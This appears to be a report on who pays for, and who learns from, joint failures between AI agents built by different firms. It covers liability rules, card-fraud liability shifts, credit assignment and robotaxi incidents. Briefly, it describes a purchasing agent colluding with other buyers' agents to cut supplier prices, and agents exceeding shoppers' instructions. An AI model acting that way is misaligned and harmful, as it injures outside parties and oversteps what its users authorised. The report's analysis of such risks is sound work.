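A statute or a marketplace's terms can determine who pays for a joint failure before it happens. Developers who know the rule will take it into account when they decide how much to spend on testing and on checks between agents. A rule that compensates the victim may still give both developers too little reason to be careful.

Suppose agents from Firms A and B interact all year, and a joint failure would cost an outside victim $100,000. Each firm can spend $6,000 a year on precautions, such as testing its agent against unfamiliar ones.

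| Who takes care | Yearly chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One firm | 12% | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Both firms | 2% | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Both firms should take care, because that makes the total cost lowest. A single company that owned both agents and paid for their failures would take care with both out of self-interest.

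### Why an equal split fails

Under strict liability, the firms pay for a failure however careful they were. Suppose each pays half. If Firm B takes no care, Firm A expects to pay 10 without care and 12 with it (6 for the care and 6 for half of the remaining loss). If Firm B does take care, Firm A expects to pay 6 without care and 7 with it. Firm A saves money by being careless in both cases, and so does Firm B, so neither takes care and their expected payments total 20. One firm's care reduces the expected loss by 8 or 10, but the firm keeps only half of that saving, less than the 6 it spends on care.

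Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this result. (Moral hazard is the tendency to take too little care when someone else bears part of the consequences.) In his model, team members choose how hard to work, nobody can observe their effort, and they divide all of their joint output among themselves. However they divide it, at least one member would gain by working less than the efficient amount.

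*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains the proof. At the efficient level of effort, slacking a little saves a member effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. To deter slacking, the member's pay must therefore fall by the full value of the lost output. But nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by that much. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by ten times as much as output did.

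The same thing happens with the two firms. If one firm is careful, care by the other reduces the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, so the other firm must lose at least 60 per failure for care to be worth its cost of 6. For both to take care, they would have to lose at least 120 between them, but the harm is only 100, so no way of dividing it gives both firms enough reason to take care.

An equal split discourages care only when care is fairly expensive. If it cost 3 a year, both firms would still be careful. In the "confirmed" case, asking what the word means costs almost nothing, so bearing half of the loss should be enough incentive to ask. An equal split does discourage precautions like joint testing with other companies' agents, and the effect grows as more firms share each loss.

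### Making the firms pay more than the harm

If each firm had to pay the full 100, both would take care. Firm A would expect to pay 18 with care and 20 without it if Firm B were careless, or 8 with care and 12 without it if Firm B were careful. But a single failure would cost the firms 200 in total, twice the harm.

Holmström's solution has the same feature. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), written for their Nobel prize, describes a "budget breaker", an outsider who takes output away from a team that performs badly. In Border's version, every member gets a bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. Because output in this version depends only on effort, a team that works properly never loses its bonus. The firms in the example would sometimes have to pay even if both were careful, because failures would still occur in 2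 percent of years.

The state can act as the budget breaker. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines two driverless cars colliding, with a loss of $25,000 to each owner. If the owners compensate each other, each still bears $25,000, the same as with no liability. Shavell proposes that each owner pay the $25,000 to the state instead. Each then bears $50,000, the full cost of the accident, and has the right incentive to buy a safe car.

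If the victim is an outsider, one firm could pay its 100 to the victim and the other could pay its 100 to the state. But the firms and the victim would all gain by settling in secret. If they agreed on 130, the victim would get more than the loss and each firm would pay 65 instead of 100. Secret settlements could then bring back the original problem, because at 65 per failure a firm is better off careless if it expects the other to be careless too.

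### Charging only the careless

Under a negligence rule, firms pay damages only if they were careless. In the example, a careless firm pays for the whole loss if the other was careful, and half if both were careless. Firm A's expected cost is 6 if it takes care. If it doesn't, its expected cost is 12 when Firm B is careful and 10 when Firm B is careless. Both firms therefore take care, and neither has to pay damages greater than the harm.

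Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that such a rule works no matter how the court divides the loss between careless parties. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, gives a short proof, shown here with the example's numbers. Two careless firms would together owe 20, while care would cost them 12 in total, or 6 each. No matter how a court divided the 20, at least one firm would owe more than 6 and would prefer to take care. The other would then owe the remaining loss of 12 alone, so it would take care too. Landes and Posner used the result to defend the older rule that a party who paid the victim could not claim contribution from the others.

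The victim's right to collect the whole loss from one careless firm affects whether firms take care. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares liability rules for two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Under joint and several liability, both keep to the legal limit. Under several liability, a firm that exceeds the limit pays only in proportion to its waste, and nobody pays the share of the firm that complied. Under that rule, a careless firm in the example might owe only half of 12, which equals the cost of care. If care cost 7, the firm would rather be careless, although it would still be best for both firms to take care.

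This is a reason to be wary of replacing joint and several liability, as many American states have done. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, urged that the debate over those reforms take such effects into account. The danger is smaller where juries divide the loss by fault, because a careful firm has no share of the fault and the careless firm owes all the damages.

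When one firm is insolvent, either joint and several liability or several liability can lead the other firm to take more care. Suppose liability is strict and Firm A is a start-up with no money. Firm A has nothing to lose, so it takes no care. Under joint and several liability, Firm B faces the whole loss and takes care, because its total cost is 18 with care and 20 without. Under several liability, it faces half the loss and doesn't take care, because its total cost is 12 with care and 10 without. Kornhauser and Revesz show that the opposite can also happen. If one polluter is insolvent, joint and several liability can leave the other with a bill larger than its assets. That firm may then pollute as if it were insolvent too, even though it would have taken care if it had faced a smaller bill.

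How a court defines causation also affects incentives. In the truck case, either agent's instruction is enough to spoil the goods, so suppose the yearly chance of failure is 20 percent unless both firms take care. Under a strict but-for test, two careless firms owe nothing, because care by just one of them would have made no difference, and so neither gains by becoming careful alone. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, point out that economists had tended to overlook this careless outcome because the outcome in which both firms are careful is also stable. They find that the NESS test and the Shapley value both remove the careless outcome. Courts that depart from the but-for test in such cases therefore give firms better incentives and reach fairer verdicts.

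Even when a negligence rule works perfectly, two careful firms pay nothing for the failures that still occur in 2 percent of years, so they have no reason to avoid deals that are hardly worth that risk. Shavell similarly argues that a fault rule would make manufacturers build safe driverless cars, but that people would drive them too much.

### What a court needs to know

The negligence rule works only if a court can tell which firm was careless. If the evidence doesn't show this, the court might hold both firms liable in equal shares. Each would then pay half of any loss whatever it had done, so neither would take care, as under the equal split.

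Firms can still have a reason to take care when the court makes mistakes. Suppose the court judges each firm's care separately and is wrong 30 percent of the time. If Firm B is careful, Firm A expects to pay 7.14 a year if it is careless and 6.51 if it is careful, including the cost of care. Care is also cheaper for Firm A if Firm B is careless. With an error rate of 40 percent, the figures are 5.76 and 6.64, and neither firm takes care. In this example, the firms take care only if the court is wrong less than about a third of the time.

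The automated attribution methods described earlier generally identify the wrong agent about that often or more. But they look for a mistake in a trace, whereas a court would ask whether a developer had tested its agent properly, and documents from before the failure might be more reliable evidence of that.

Golding also considers courts with imperfect information. If a court makes moderate errors that the firms can't predict either, it can usually correct for them by adjusting the standard of care. If the firms know more than the court about their own care, a right of contribution can produce better results than no contribution, because dividing the loss gives the court a second way to influence the firms. This counts against Landes and Posner's defence of the older rule, since developers will nearly always know more about their agents than a court does.

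Evidence about care would even improve strict liability. Suppose the firms always pay exactly 100 between them, but a careful firm pays only a quarter if the other was careless. If Firm B is careless, Firm A expects to pay 9 with care and 10 without it. If Firm B is careful, Firm A expects to pay 7 with care and 9 without it. Both firms therefore take care, the victim recovers everything, and there is no surplus to hand to the state. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which assumes that only the joint outcome is visible.

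Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, proposes a similar rule for accidents such as those between drivers and pedestrians, which would divide liability by how much each party's actions made the accident more likely. But Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, show that when shares depend on care, strictly liable parties may compete for lower shares and take too much care if each party's precautions make the other's more effective. They tend to take too little care when one party's precautions can replace the other's.

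### Rules fixed before any failure

If evidence about care is going to be poor, firms or legislators can choose a simpler rule in advance. The results in the example vary a good deal:

| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One named firm bears every loss | That firm | 18 |
| Each side bears half of every loss | Neither | 20 |
| A fund pays, with a flat levy on every developer | Neither | 20 |
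| A marketplace charges both firms 80 for each failure | Both | 14 |

The **cheapest avoider**, a phrase associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. Putting the whole loss on that party gives it a full incentive to take care and gives everyone else none. This is only a small improvement in the example, because both firms' care is valuable, but it is much better when one firm's care is enough. Suppose care by either firm reduces the chance of failure to 2 percent, and care by the second firm adds nothing. A firm that bears every loss would take care, for a total cost of 8. Under an equal split, each firm would prefer the other to take care, so both might wait.

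The "confirmed" case is of this kind, because a question from either agent would have saved the goods. Both firms could add the question cheaply, so which firm is liable matters less than whether both know in advance. Burgess's Downstream Principle, which puts responsibility on the receiver of a message, would work reasonably well here. A fixed rule is harder to justify when the firms' costs of prevention differ and keep changing, since it may soon put liability on the firm with the higher costs.

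**A presumption against the delegating agent.** Srinivasan proposes a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears the loss unless it shows otherwise. If that developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it took care, it would have a reason to keep good records. If neither side had records, it would bear the whole loss, which would at least lead it to take care. But developers might redesign their agents to avoid counting as orchestrators, for example by having them post open requests for help instead of choosing a particular agent.

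**Platform terms.** A marketplace can define what "confirmed" means for everyone who trades there, which would prevent that failure altogether. It can also hold deposits and act as Holmström's budget breaker. If it takes 80 from each firm after a failure, each firm does better by taking care, whatever the other does. The victim gets 100 of the 160, which leaves 60. The marketplace should not keep the 60, because it would then profit from failures. It could use the money to lower every trader's fees, so that the two firms involved get back very little of it. But a marketplace that charged this much might lose traders to a more lenient competitor.

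**Each side bears its own loss.** Motor insurers and offshore oil companies call this arrangement knock-for-knock. If half of each loss falls on each firm's side, it gives the same incentives as an equal split, so neither firm takes care. Its advantage is that nobody has to investigate. The negligence rule reduces the total cost from 20 to 14, but the firms still have one failure every fifty years to argue about. Knock-for-knock is cheaper only if that argument costs more than 300, three times the loss itself. Experts and lawyers could easily cost three times as much as a $12,000 shipment, so knock-for-knock may well suit small commercial losses.

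Users may have no reason to prevent their agents from causing losses that fall on outsiders. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to limit what they pay suppliers. The suppliers would bear the loss, and the buyers would have no reason to stop the agreement.

A no-fault fund pays victims without asking who was to blame. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out such a fund for people injured by highly automated vehicles, financed by a levy on manufacturers. This would help victims who can't prove fault. But if the levy doesn't depend on a developer's own record, the developer saves nothing by being careful. A better design would charge each developer the full loss for every failure involving its agent and use the surplus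 to reduce the general levy. A fund could do this more easily than a court, because it doesn't have to match each payment to one victim's loss.

**Compulsory insurance.** Insurance guarantees that the victim gets paid even if a developer has no money. It also affects incentives. Without it, a firm with assets of 50 can't lose 100, and in the example the threat of losing 50 isn't enough to make care worthwhile. But an insured firm no longer bears the loss itself, so it has an incentive to take care only if careful firms pay lower premiums.

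An insurer could offer a discount for care that it has checked. Suppose the firms split every loss equally and have different insurers. When Firm A takes care, its insurer saves only 4 or 5 in expected claims, which is too little to fund a discount of 6. The moral hazard between the firms has passed to their insurers. An insurer that covered both firms would save 18 if both took care, so it could give each a discount of 7 and still save money. Making every developer buy insurance may therefore improve safety less than having one insurer, or a pool of insurers, cover both sides of a marketplace.

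### The card-fraud liability shift

American card networks have tried putting the loss on whichever party failed to take a specific precaution. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The networks then moved the loss to the merchant if the card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal that could read the chip. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed explains that the bank remained liable if both sides had adopted chips or neither had.

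In the example, this rule leads both firms to take care. Suppose Firm A is the bank, Firm B is the merchant, and taking care means adopting chips. If Firm B is careless, Firm A expects to pay 20 without care and 6 with it. If Firm B is careful, Firm A expects to pay 12 without care and 8 with it. Firm A therefore takes care whatever Firm B does. Firm B then expects to pay 12 without care and 6 with it, so it takes care too. The payments never exceed the harm, the victim is never left unpaid, and the only evidence needed is whether each side had the technology.

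Enforcement was also simple, because nobody had to sue. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes how merchants bore the loss through chargebacks, which take the money back from them through the card network.

The rule appears to have changed behaviour. According to the Kansas City Fed, the share of in-person payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card rose from less than 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. The networks had announced the liability shift in 2011 and 2012, but chip use was still tiny when it took effect, which suggests that the threat of paying for fraud mattered. Chips might have spread without the rule, as they had in other countries, often under government mandates.

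The effect on fraud was much less impressive. The Kansas City Fed has figures for debit cards, measured in cents lost per $100 spent in person:

| Type of debit network | Counterfeit fraud, 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally use PINs | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

One likely reason is that criminals copied magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the terminal read the stripe instead. Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud* repeats a much more favorable figure from Visa. But that figure covers only merchants that accepted chips, so it would show a drop even if criminals had just moved to other shops. Fortune (2015) had already reported that after chips arrived in other countries, fraud moved elsewhere, including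 to cross-border payments.

On networks like Visa and Mastercard, losses from lost or stolen cards rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021. A PIN would have made stolen cards harder to use, but these networks relied on signatures and stopped requiring even those in 2018. The liability shift rewarded merchants for installing chip terminals, not for checking who held the card. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem. As the Royal Swedish Academy describes their work, paying people for what is easy to measure draws effort away from everything else, as when teachers teach to the test.

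The shift also moved much of the cost of fraud to merchants. By 2021, merchants on networks like Visa and Mastercard were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud, compared with 4.3 cents for banks. Cardholders' losses had risen to 2.5 cents, though the rules protecting them hadn't changed. Hayashi could not explain the rise.

A marketplace for agents could copy the rule by choosing one precaution and making the side that lacked it bear the loss. The structured acknowledgement that Reid and colleagues suggest is a good candidate, because the message log would show whether each agent had sent one. In the "confirmed" case, a firm whose agent committed without stating its terms would pay for the spoiled goods. The card figures suggest that most developers would add the feature quickly, but that some agents would send the acknowledgement without comparing it with the reply. The marketplace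 would therefore need to revise the rule as new kinds of failure appeared.

### What payment networks offer in 2026

The same card networks are now preparing for purchases by AI agents. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how the networks are setting the rules for these purchases through payments between businesses, and predicts that whoever decides what the software may do will hold the most valuable position.

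Knowing which agent made a purchase helps identify whom it was acting for, but doesn't show whether anyone was careless. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may also see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised. At a banking conference in November 2026, panellists were still discussing how banks could check this.

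A signed mandate could determine who bears the loss from an agent's faulty order, much as the chip terminal did for card fraud. A merchant that accepted an order without a mandate would bear the loss, and an agent's provider would bear it if the agent exceeded its mandate. This rule would need only evidence that the parties could produce at the time of sale.

Weak consumer demand may delay any test of these rules. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) finds that many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned about the safety of agents' purchases. A clear promise about who pays when a purchase goes wrong would probably reassure shoppers. But if the card network refunded them and spread the cost over everyone's fees, like a no-fault fund with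 a flat levy, the agents' developers would have little reason to take more care.

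## Whether anyone receives the signal needed to correct the failure

A developer that will have to pay for the next failure has a reason to prevent it, but may not know that the last one happened or what to change in its agent. A corrective signal is information that reaches someone able and motivated to change an agent, and that shows what to change. A joint failure produces one only under five conditions:

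1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone recognises it as a result of how two agents interact, and not as a one-off.
3. The information reaches a party that can change one of the agents.
4. It shows that party what to change.
5. That party has a reason to make the change.

In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on teams of agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a diagnosis is of little use if nobody can act on it, and that attempts at improvement lack direction without one. When the agents come from two firms, one firm may have the diagnosis while only the other can act on it.

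### Five ordinary channels

In the "confirmed" case, the seller notices a failed delivery. The buyer notices nothing until somebody asks about the goods. To the seller this looks like a customer who failed to turn up, and to the buyer like a supplier who shipped too early. The table gives a rough judgement of how well five ordinary channels would do with that failure. (Telemetry is data that software automatically sends back to its developer.)

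| Channel | Does someone notice? | Do they recognise an interaction? | Does a developer hear of it? | Does it show what to change? | Does it give a reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Some |
| Telemetry | Only if the agent logs a failure | Not from one side | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Lawsuits | Large losses only | Often, once both sides disclose records | Yes | Sometimes | Strong |
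| Insurance premiums | Insured losses only | Only if one insurer covers both sides | Yes, if the developer is insured | No | Strong, if careful firms pay less |
| Lost custom | Yes | No | Late | No | Strong |

People complain to whoever they can find. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes and finally called the police. A Waymo has its maker's name on it, but the seller of the spoiled goods may not know that Firm A exists and would probably complain to the buyer.

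Telemetry goes straight to the developer, but an agent that did what its developer intended has no error to report. Firm B's data would include the failed delivery, but only among many others that failed for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong address. Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation sees everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they belong to. The same gap can exist with only two organisations.

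Lawsuits give the strongest reason to act, and a court can order both firms to produce their logs. But few people would sue over $12,000, and courts are slow. The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash. The jury's fault percentages were no help to an engineer, although the plaintiffs' suggestions for a safer design might have helped.

Higher premiums and lost customers give a developer a reason to change something but don't show what to change. After a third spoiled shipment, the seller might replace Firm B's agent with one from Firm C that also ships when it sees "confirmed".

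The channels work better together. A complaint that includes an order number lets Firm B find the right log entry and see that its agent treated the order as binding. Firm B would still need someone to explain why the buyer disagreed.

Investigators can also see an interaction problem where there isn't one. In June 2025, two Waymos came into contact in Mesa, Arizona, while both were driving themselves. According to Waymo's crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), a passenger in the moving car had opened a door, which hit the other car's mirror. Anyone who counted collisions between self-driving cars to find coordination faults would wrongly include this one.

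### When both firms get the same signal

Suppose Firms A and B both learn exactly what happened, and both want to fix it. They can still fail, for a reason familiar from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents learn by trial and reward. A shared reward shows how well the team did but not which agent helped. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment, and one standard tool for it is the difference reward:

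agent *i*'s difference reward = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* with agent *i*'s action replaced by a default)

Here *z* is what all the agents did and *G* is the value of the result. In the "confirmed" case, *G*(*z*) is −$12,000. Each agent's default is the other reading of the word. If the buyer's agent had used Y instead of X, the deal would have succeeded and *G* would have been zero, so its difference reward is −$12,000. The seller's agent also gets the full −$12,000 by the same calculation, so each developer concludes that its own agent should switch readings.

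If both switch, the readings clash again and the next shipment spoils too. The calculation again gives −$12,000 for each agent, so both firms switch back. They could continue like this indefinitely, although neither makes an arithmetic error. The method is appealing because, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains, any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the shared result. This is true only while the other agents don't change.

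The firms can break the deadlock by choosing at random whether to switch. If each independently switches with probability one half, there is a one-half chance each round that exactly one switches, which ends the mismatch. With one shipment per round, one more shipment spoils on average, and there is a one in eight chance of losing at least three more. No other probability works better, because if each firm switches with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one switches is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at one half.

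Coin tosses work much less well for ten firms that all trade with one another, because all ten would end up with the same reading in only one round out of 512, on average. They would do better if each firm counted its failures and switched when it failed with more than half of its partners. If six firms use X and four use Y, each Y firm fails with six of its nine partners and switches, while each X firm fails with only four and stays. Everyone then uses X after one round. But if the firms are split five and five, every firm fails with five of its nine partners, so all ten switch and are still split five and five.

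A public norm solves the problem by making the default action to follow the norm. If the norm is X, the buyer's agent already follows it, so replacing its action with the default changes nothing and its difference reward is zero. The seller's agent still gets −$12,000, so only Firm B has a reason to switch. Y would work equally well as the norm, as long as both firms know which one it is, and a norm can cover ten firms as easily as two.

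A coordinator, such as a marketplace operator, can do the same without a norm by asking Firm B to switch and Firm A to stay as it is. The coordinator needs to know both readings and have enough authority that the firms comply. Firms that announce their changes and take turns need neither a norm nor a coordinator, but each must know who the other is.

The difference reward fails in the truck case just as the but-for test did. Either instruction alone was enough to spoil the goods, so the reward is zero for each agent and neither developer learns that anything needs to change.

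### From simulators to language models

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, traces the difference reward to 1999 work by Wolpert and Tumer. In 2007, Tumer and Agogino calculated it for air traffic by running their simulator once more for each agent. These extra runs take a lot of computation, and calculating the difference reward requires either a simulator that can return to an earlier moment or a complete formula for the reward.

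Later methods avoid the extra runs by learning to predict what would have happened. The best known, COMA (2018), trains a program called a critic to predict the team's result for each action an agent could have taken. It then compares the prediction for the chosen action with the average prediction for all the actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead compares the chosen action with a default picked at random from the agent's past actions.

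Both methods would fail on the "confirmed" order. The buyer's agent always uses X, so its weighted average equals the result of using X, and every action in its history is also X. The comparison gives zero for both agents. These methods suit agents that experiment during training, not finished products with fixed behavior.

Credit based on learned predictions can also be badly wrong. Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator that can replay any moment with the same random events but a different action. Eight firefighting units learned to work together under different kinds of reward. Their final burning score, where lower is better, was 26.6 percent with a shared reward and 20.9 percent with difference rewards calculated by replay. Credit from a learned, COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

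Moghaddasi then checked four trained critics against replay. The critics predicted the team's overall results well, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A developer could make the same mistake with telemetry by building a model that accurately predicts which deals will fail but misidentifies which change would save them.

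Researchers now apply similar methods to language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents on mathematics problems, with one agent reasoning about the problem and the other writing the answer. They measured the first agent's contribution by comparing the pair's results with the second agent's results when it answered alone. In their main comparison, training with this measure beat training with a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the main test for all four models. On another test, one model's score rose from 25 to 35 percent, but another's fell from 57.5 to 45 percent.

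Li and colleagues could not measure the second agent's contribution the same way, because removing it leaves no answer. Similarly, removing the buyer's agent from a trade leaves no trade, so a useful default has to be a different way of buying. Someone has to choose that default, and the researchers could do so in these experiments because they controlled every agent and set the goal.

### One firm with both logs

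A firm whose own agents collide with each other is in nearly as good a position as those researchers. In July 2025, two driverless Waymo cars collided at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport. Waymo told Teslarati that the cars had been moving slowly with no passengers and that it was investigating the cause (*Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport*, 2025).

A report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2025) almost certainly describes the same collision. The public version omits the exact day and place, but the month, the city and the points of contact match. One Waymo reversed out of a parking space and stopped, ready to pull forward and to the left. A second Waymo then began reversing out of the space on the first car's left. The first car moved forward, and its front left corner hit the second car's right side. Both cars were driving themselves, and both needed towing.

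Waymo had both cars' records and could change the software in either. It also had two damaged cars, so most of the five conditions were met from the start. It still had to work out what to change, but could coordinate any repair across both cars and avoid a double switch. Neither Teslarati's article nor the NHTSA report gives a cause or describes a repair, so the case shows only that Waymo was well placed to learn from the collision.

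Such trouble can occur even when one company owns every agent. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and two of them appeared to touch. Residents filmed it, and Hoodline (2025) reports that a second video appears to show a Waymo employee arriving to deal with the cars. Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*.

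When cars from different firms get in each other's way, nobody automatically has all the records. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) describes a video from Austin, Texas, of robotaxis from Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox meeting on a narrow street lined with parked cars. The Waymo kept edging forward. Tesla's Cybercab tried to back out of the way, then moved forward and back several times without clearing the jam. The cars had no means of negotiating with each other. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) suggests that more such jams can be expected because developers trained these cars to deal with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis behave erratically in different ways.

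Bystanders noticed that failure and could easily see that the cars were obstructing each other, but it is much less clear what to change. Each firm could study its own car's data, but Tesla's data wouldn't explain why the Waymo kept coming. The three companies could exchange information, as Waymo and Serve did after their collision, or as MIT and Cornell did more thoroughly in 2007. They would have to choose to do so, whereas in Phoenix Waymo already had all the records.

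A second Austin standoff, in November 2026, was probably simpler. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts by a passenger in the Cybercab, who wrote that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped facing his car, while another Waymo came up behind. If that is accurate, any car in the Cybercab's position would have been stuck. The standoff was then closer to a fault in one agent than to a joint failure, and Waymo could correct it without data from Tesla.

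### Nine failures each, or 45 together

Even firms that study every failure may see too few to find the cause. Suppose the agents of ten developers all deal with one another. Ten developers make 45 pairs. Each pair has 100,000 interactions a year, and one interaction in 100,000 fails. Each firm then sees nine failures among 900,000 interactions, one with each partner, and could easily dismiss them as nine unrelated accidents. Pooled data would show 45 failures, possibly with a common cause. (The firms' own counts add up to 90, because each failure appears in two firms' records.)

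Firms A and B don't have this difficulty, because their agents' fixed readings conflict on every order. Rare failures that depend on the circumstances are harder to diagnose. Suppose half of all order messages omit a payment date, and the omission doubles the risk of failure. On average, the date would be missing in six of a firm's nine failures and in 30 of the pooled 45.

If the missing date made no difference, the date would be missing from six or more of a firm's nine failures about 25 percent of the time, so an engineer should not conclude much from that. It would be missing from 30 or more of the 45 pooled failures only about 2 percent of the time, which is a good reason to investigate. Pooling therefore makes it easier to tell a cause from a coincidence.

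Regulators already group incidents this way when they all involve one company's product. Fortune (2024) reports that NHTSA was investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, partly to look for "any commonalities". Waymo's name linked those incidents, but in the example no firm's name would appear on more than nine of the 45.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many interactions went well. Nine failures would be alarming in 900 interactions but not in 900,000. The US insurance industry's road safety institute, IIHS, notes that no national rule requires operators of highly automated vehicles to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage, including 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024, but other companies publish little or nothing. For trading agents, the equivalent would be the number of completed deals, which many firms would consider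 a trade secret.

### Why firms may fix most failures anyway

The ten-firm example is unfavourable because it spreads the failures so evenly. If *n* equally active firms all deal with one another, each takes part in 2/*n* of the failures. That is a fifth with ten firms but two-thirds with three, or 30 of the 45. If a few large developers come to supply most agents, each may see enough failures to find most patterns without anyone else's data.

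A marketplace is in an even better position because it can see both sides' messages in every deal and often the outcome. It may not see how each agent interpreted a message, but it could notice that orders between two particular developers' agents usually end in a dispute. Firms that trade with each other every week would notice this too. Their agents would repeat the failure until someone at one firm called the other, and both firms would want to keep the relationship.

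The most important reason for optimism is that one firm can often repair a joint failure alone. In the "confirmed" case, switching to the other reading is a risky repair because it works only if the other firm stays as it is. An agent that asks what the word means, and acts on the answer, works whatever the other firm does:

| | Firm B keeps Y | Firm B switches to X | Firm B's agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
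| **Firm A keeps X** | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Firm A switches to Y** | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| **Firm A's agent asks** | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The double switch is therefore a problem only for firms that choose the wrong kind of repair. If both firms adopt the question, their repairs don't conflict. Firm A needs to know only that some agents use a different reading, not which one Firm B uses. It can learn this from a single well-investigated failure, so for this repair the five conditions have to hold for just one of the two firms.

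Reid and colleagues list other precautions that a firm can take without its counterpart's help. It can limit what its agent can do, use fixed formats for the information agents exchange, and have its own testers play a hostile counterpart. It can also require a person to approve any large or irreversible commitment. These precautions make an agent slower or less versatile, so they are easiest to justify for routine work, such as taking orders from a catalogue.

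One agent can't always correct a joint failure on its own. A question helps only if the other agent understands it and answers accurately, and an agent with a fixed set of replies may not. In some failures, one side can do nothing useful. If the passenger's account is right, no change to the Cybercab's software would have freed it from between the two Waymos.

A repair by one firm can also keep the other from learning that there was a problem. Once Firm A's agent asks its question, orders between the two agents stop failing, but Firm B's agent may go on shipping perishable goods to any other buyer whose agent uses "confirmed" to mean a hold.

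## Sharing incident data across firms

If Firm A told other developers what it had learned about "confirmed", Firm B could change its agent before another shipment spoiled. Airlines once had no way to share such lessons. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 "for the approach" to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but the controller assumed they would stay high enough to clear the hills. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

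### What a useful report contains

Suppose Firm C had no part in the spoiled order. It should be able to read a report of the failure and work out whether its own agent has the same problem. For that, the report needs:

- both agents' developers and software versions
- the messages at the handoff, in order
- what each agent took those messages to mean, and what it did next
- the outcome, including the cost and who noticed
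- near misses, such as an order where the readings differed but a warehouse worker phoned the buyer before loading the truck.

Firm C learns most from the two readings because only they show the mismatch. Near misses are worth including because they are usually far more common than losses, and firms have less reason to hide them.

Existing forms cover only part of this list. The table compares the crash report that NHTSA requires for automated vehicles, the report that California's SB 53 requires for serious incidents involving the largest AI models, and *Incident 881*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Waymo and Serve collision.

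| | NHTSA crash report | SB 53 report | Incident Database entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporter's own system** | Yes, with version | Not a required field | Named, no version |
| **Other developer's system** | No field | No field | Named, no version |
| **What passed between them** | Both vehicles' movements | Only in a short description | Only in a press summary |
| **Each side's reading** | Only if the narrative includes it | Only in a short description | No |
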